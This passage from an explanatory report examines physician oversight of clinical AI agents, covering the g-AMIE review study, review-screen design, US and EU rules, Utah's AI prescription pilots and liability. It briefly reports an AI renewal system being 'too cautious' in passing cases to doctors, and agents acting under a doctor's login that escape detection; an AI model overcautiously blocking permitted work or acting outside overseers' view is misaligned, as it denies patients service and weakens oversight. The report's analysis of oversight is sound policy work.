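The editing results are less encouraging for oversight that relies on a physician's sign-off. The reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. The graders also thought the reviewers had not edited the message to the patient appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

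The way the study worked may explain some of this. The reviewers had no special training, and g-AMIE's diagnoses left them less to improve. They may also have edited for purposes the graders did not consider, such as billing. Edits did improve the follow-up recommendations, and Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers consistently corrected invented or misremembered facts. In one such error, g-AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated gallbladder inflammation less likely.

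Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. It took slightly longer than reviewing a human interviewer's case, probably because g-AMIE wrote longer notes. The physicians found the reviewing demanding. The human interviewers were not used to withholding advice, so their scores are weak evidence of how they would perform in a clinic. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed all its authors.

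The study suggests that a system can hold its advice for review, but not that review reliably improves the advice. A hospital should test its reviewers as well as its agent before treating the reviewers' approval as a safeguard.

### What a reviewer needs to see

Ten outpatient physicians helped design the review screen for g-AMIE. It shows the patient's main complaint at the top, the full conversation on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. A reviewer can check the note against the conversation.

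An agent that searches a patient record is harder to review, because the mistake may be in a part of the record that it never opened. Kantor argues that the supervisor's job changes from inspecting an answer to governing a workflow, sometimes after the agent has already finished. Few doctors will have time to read a log of 40 searches. To judge the apixaban order, a doctor would need a shorter screen with:

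- the proposed order beside the patient's current prescriptions
- her age, weight and creatinine, each with its date and a link to the record
- the dosing rule and the conditions she meets
- anything the agent looked for and did not find, and where it looked
- evidence that conflicts with the recommendation
- every change the agent has already made to the record, including any that failed

The software should fetch these values from the record, not from the agent's draft. The full log should be available from the same screen for cases that look wrong.

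The review screen should also be separate from the note that goes into the patient's record. In the AMIE study, reviewers often shortened the notes by deleting g-AMIE's justification for its diagnosis. A reviewer needs that justification, though a colleague who reads the note later may not.

Review also depends on the clinician's skill. Kantor suggests that medicine may now be at "peak oversight", because today's clinicians trained before AI was widespread. Their successors may have to supervise work they have never learned to do. One precaution would be to have trainees choose a dose before they see the agent's recommendation.

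### Agents that the hospital has not approved

A hospital can only supervise the agents it knows about. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials, 72% of whom said that AI tools or agents were entering use without formal approval from the IT department. Imprivata, a digital security company with a commercial interest in the problem, commissioned the survey. The figure also includes AI tools that are not agents, and it measures how many officials reported the practice, not how many agents were unapproved.

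Even a simple tool can cause harm this way. In 2024, a meeting assistant joined a physicians' meeting at an Ontario hospital through an old calendar invitation. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked there. The assistant did not need access to the patient record to disclose its contents.

An agent that uses a doctor's login is particularly hard to detect, because the hospital's logs record its actions as the doctor's. Giving every approved agent its own identity would make its actions easier to distinguish from a doctor's. Imprivata's chief medical officer, Sean Kelly, also recommends credentials that let an agent do one task for a limited time. Staff may turn to unapproved tools because the approved ones are slow or missing, so a hospital that only blocks unapproved tools could lead staff to hide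 their use.

### US law: can the clinician review the basis?

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes some decision support software from its definition of a medical device. To qualify under section 520(o)(1)(E), which Congress added in 2016, a software function must meet four conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns or signals from devices such as heart monitors.
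- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's results or a guideline.
- It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software for a decision about an individual patient.

An apixaban agent that only drafts a dose could plausibly meet these conditions, because the dosing rule is public and a doctor can check three values against it in a minute. This exclusion does not cover an agent that signs the order, which does more than support a professional, or one that interprets scans, which fails the first condition. It also does not cover software that advises patients directly.

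The last condition is hard to meet when an agent takes many steps. If a diagnosis rests on 40 searches and a model's reading of several notes, a doctor may have to repeat much of the work to check its basis. The model's written reasoning may not describe what produced the answer, and a list of sources doesn't show what the agent failed to find. Software might therefore formally allow a doctor to review its basis but still leave them dependent on its answer.

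The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave one recommendation, rather than a list of options, generally counted as a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements on such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This should help an apixaban dosing tool, because the label normally gives one dose for each patient. The doctor must still be able to review the basis for the recommendation. The guidance describes the FDA's current thinking and does not change the statute.

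Dinc and Ardic argue that device rules assume a fixed algorithm with separate outputs, whereas an agent takes a series of actions and changes course as results arrive. They leave open whether regulators should validate a whole agent or each of its capabilities. Testing the parts alone would miss the fault in the apixaban run, where the calculation and the order form both worked.

### EU law: device rules and human oversight

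The European Union has no equivalent exclusion for advice that a clinician can review. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if the manufacturer intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating individual patients. Rule 11 places software that informs these decisions in risk class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if the decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A wrong dose of the blood thinner apixaban can cause a fatal bleed, so an agent that helps prescribe it could fall into a high class even if a doctor signs every order. An independent organization must assess devices in all three classes before they go on sale.

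The EU's AI Act generally treats AI in such devices as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop the system. Hospitals that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Hospitals must also keep any automatic system logs that they control for at least six months.

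These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The device rules still apply in the meantime.

### Utah's pilot of automated prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether an agent can take over a decision that the law reserves for licensed professionals. A 2024 state law lets officials agree to suspend enforcement of certain state rules for a particular company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) signed a 12-month agreement of this kind with Doctronic, whose system renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days.

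In a Utah pilot of AI prescription renewals, a patient confirms their identity and answers questions about their health, and the system looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). It then either recommends a renewal or passes the request to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. At launch, the pilot covered 190 common medicines at $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

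The pilot began with physicians reviewing renewals, although some early coverage said that the system worked without them. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before they reach a pharmacy, and would then check a random sample of about 10%. In August 2026, the pilot was still in its first phase, with doctors reviewing every case, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

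TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results for the first five months as percentages. The table converts them to numbers per 1,000 requests.

| System's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65, because they wanted more information |
| Pass to a physician (280) | 193 | 87, because the system was too cautious |

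If these rates stayed the same after review fell to a 10% sample, then for every 1,000 requests the system would send out about 65 renewals that a physician would have held back. The sample would include six or seven of them.

In an update about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rates the risk in the reported disagreements from none to "minor-to-moderate". It mentions no reports of serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefit. A later presentation by the State of Utah reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. If so, some disagreements may reflect differences between doctors rather than mistakes by the system.

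The evidence has important gaps, however. The sample was small, and the reviewing physicians worked with Doctronic. They also based their decisions on information the system had gathered, so they might not have noticed a question it failed to ask. The state has since begun an independent review.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in a letter of 20 April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. It asked the state to suspend the pilot, because renewing a drug safely can mean reassessing the dose, side effects and interactions. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician reviewed every renewal in the first phase. The state continued the pilot but removed one drug from the list, or two, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

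In October 2026, Utah announced three more pilots, one of which allows first prescriptions. Nolla Health's app scores a patient's acne from facial photographs and chooses from eight skin medicines. For the first 100 patients, physicians review prescriptions before the app sends them. For the next 400, they review prescriptions weekly, after the app has sent them. From then on, they check at least 10% once a month.

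According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the app can move to the next phase only if it agrees with physicians at least 95% of the time and misses no "hard stops", or patients who should not receive the drug. Meeting the second condition may prove little in such a small group. If only ten of the first 100 patients had a reason to stop, an app that misses a quarter of such patients on average would still have about a 6% chance of catching all ten.

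Utah has also signed agreements that let Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health test AI tools and report their findings, as KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) describes. But Holland & Knight stress that Utah can suspend only its own enforcement, so federal drug and device law still applies. Some experts think Doctronic's system needs FDA oversight, but the agency has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

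### Who is responsible for a mistake?

Dinc and Ardic write that accountability stays with clinicians, because licensed professionals have the authority to accept, change or reject an agent's advice. There are good reasons for this view. A patient needs an identifiable person who can explain a decision and correct it, and software can't lose a license. Clinicians who could blame the software for mistakes would also have less reason to check its work.

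In support, Dinc and Ardic cite *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024). Lawton and colleagues object that the usual arrangement can reduce a clinician to a final check on the AI's advice while leaving them legally accountable for the result of a recommendation they could neither fully understand nor control. They add that this can worsen the distress clinicians feel after a patient comes to harm, and leave them less able to discuss what the patient wants. They prefer other ways of dividing the work between clinicians and AI.

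The disagreement depends largely on whether the clinician had a real chance to catch the mistake. If the review screen showed the creatinine of 1.7 and its date, and the doctor signed for 5 mg anyway, it seems fair to hold the doctor responsible. If the screen showed only 1.1, the doctor could have found the error only by repeating the agent's search. The developer and the hospital each had more control over that mistake than the doctor did, because the developer built the search and the hospital chose the screen and decided how many orders one doctor had to review in an hour.

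Nolla's prescriptions come close to what Lawton and colleagues fear. Each carries a clinician's name, although no person writes it. Once physicians check only a sample, the named clinician may never have seen the prescription. A physician can reasonably take responsibility for how such a service works, but not for a judgement about an individual patient that they had no chance to make.

Doctors do not always bear all the legal liability. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its system to the same standard as a physician. But according to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford found the original contract unclear about the company's accountability if an error injured a patient. Utah has since listed changes to the terms that clarify liability. The Utah Department of Commerce specifies that the agreement for a separate pilot, which renews prescriptions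 for psychiatric drugs, does not waive any liability or legal remedies if a patient is harmed. Holland & Knight writes that the three newest agreements also provide no liability shield and don't change the professional standard of care.

In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will be able to claim compensation from the manufacturer of defective software without proving negligence, but must still show that the defect caused the harm. Claiming against the manufacturer does not prevent the patient from also claiming against a negligent doctor or hospital.

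Responsibility can also shift after a hospital signs a contract. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool its customers have already accepted, and the changes get less scrutiny than the original tool did. A contract could require the vendor to announce such changes and give the hospital time to test them. If the hospital then used the new version without testing it, the hospital would bear more of the responsibility for a mistake that testing would have found.

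To assign responsibility fairly, investigators need to know what the doctor saw, not only what the agent did. The audit log should therefore store the agent's version, the review screen as it appeared at signing, and any edits the doctor made. Without a copy of the screen, investigators may be unable to tell whether the doctor ignored an abnormal result, such as a creatinine of 1.7, or never saw it.
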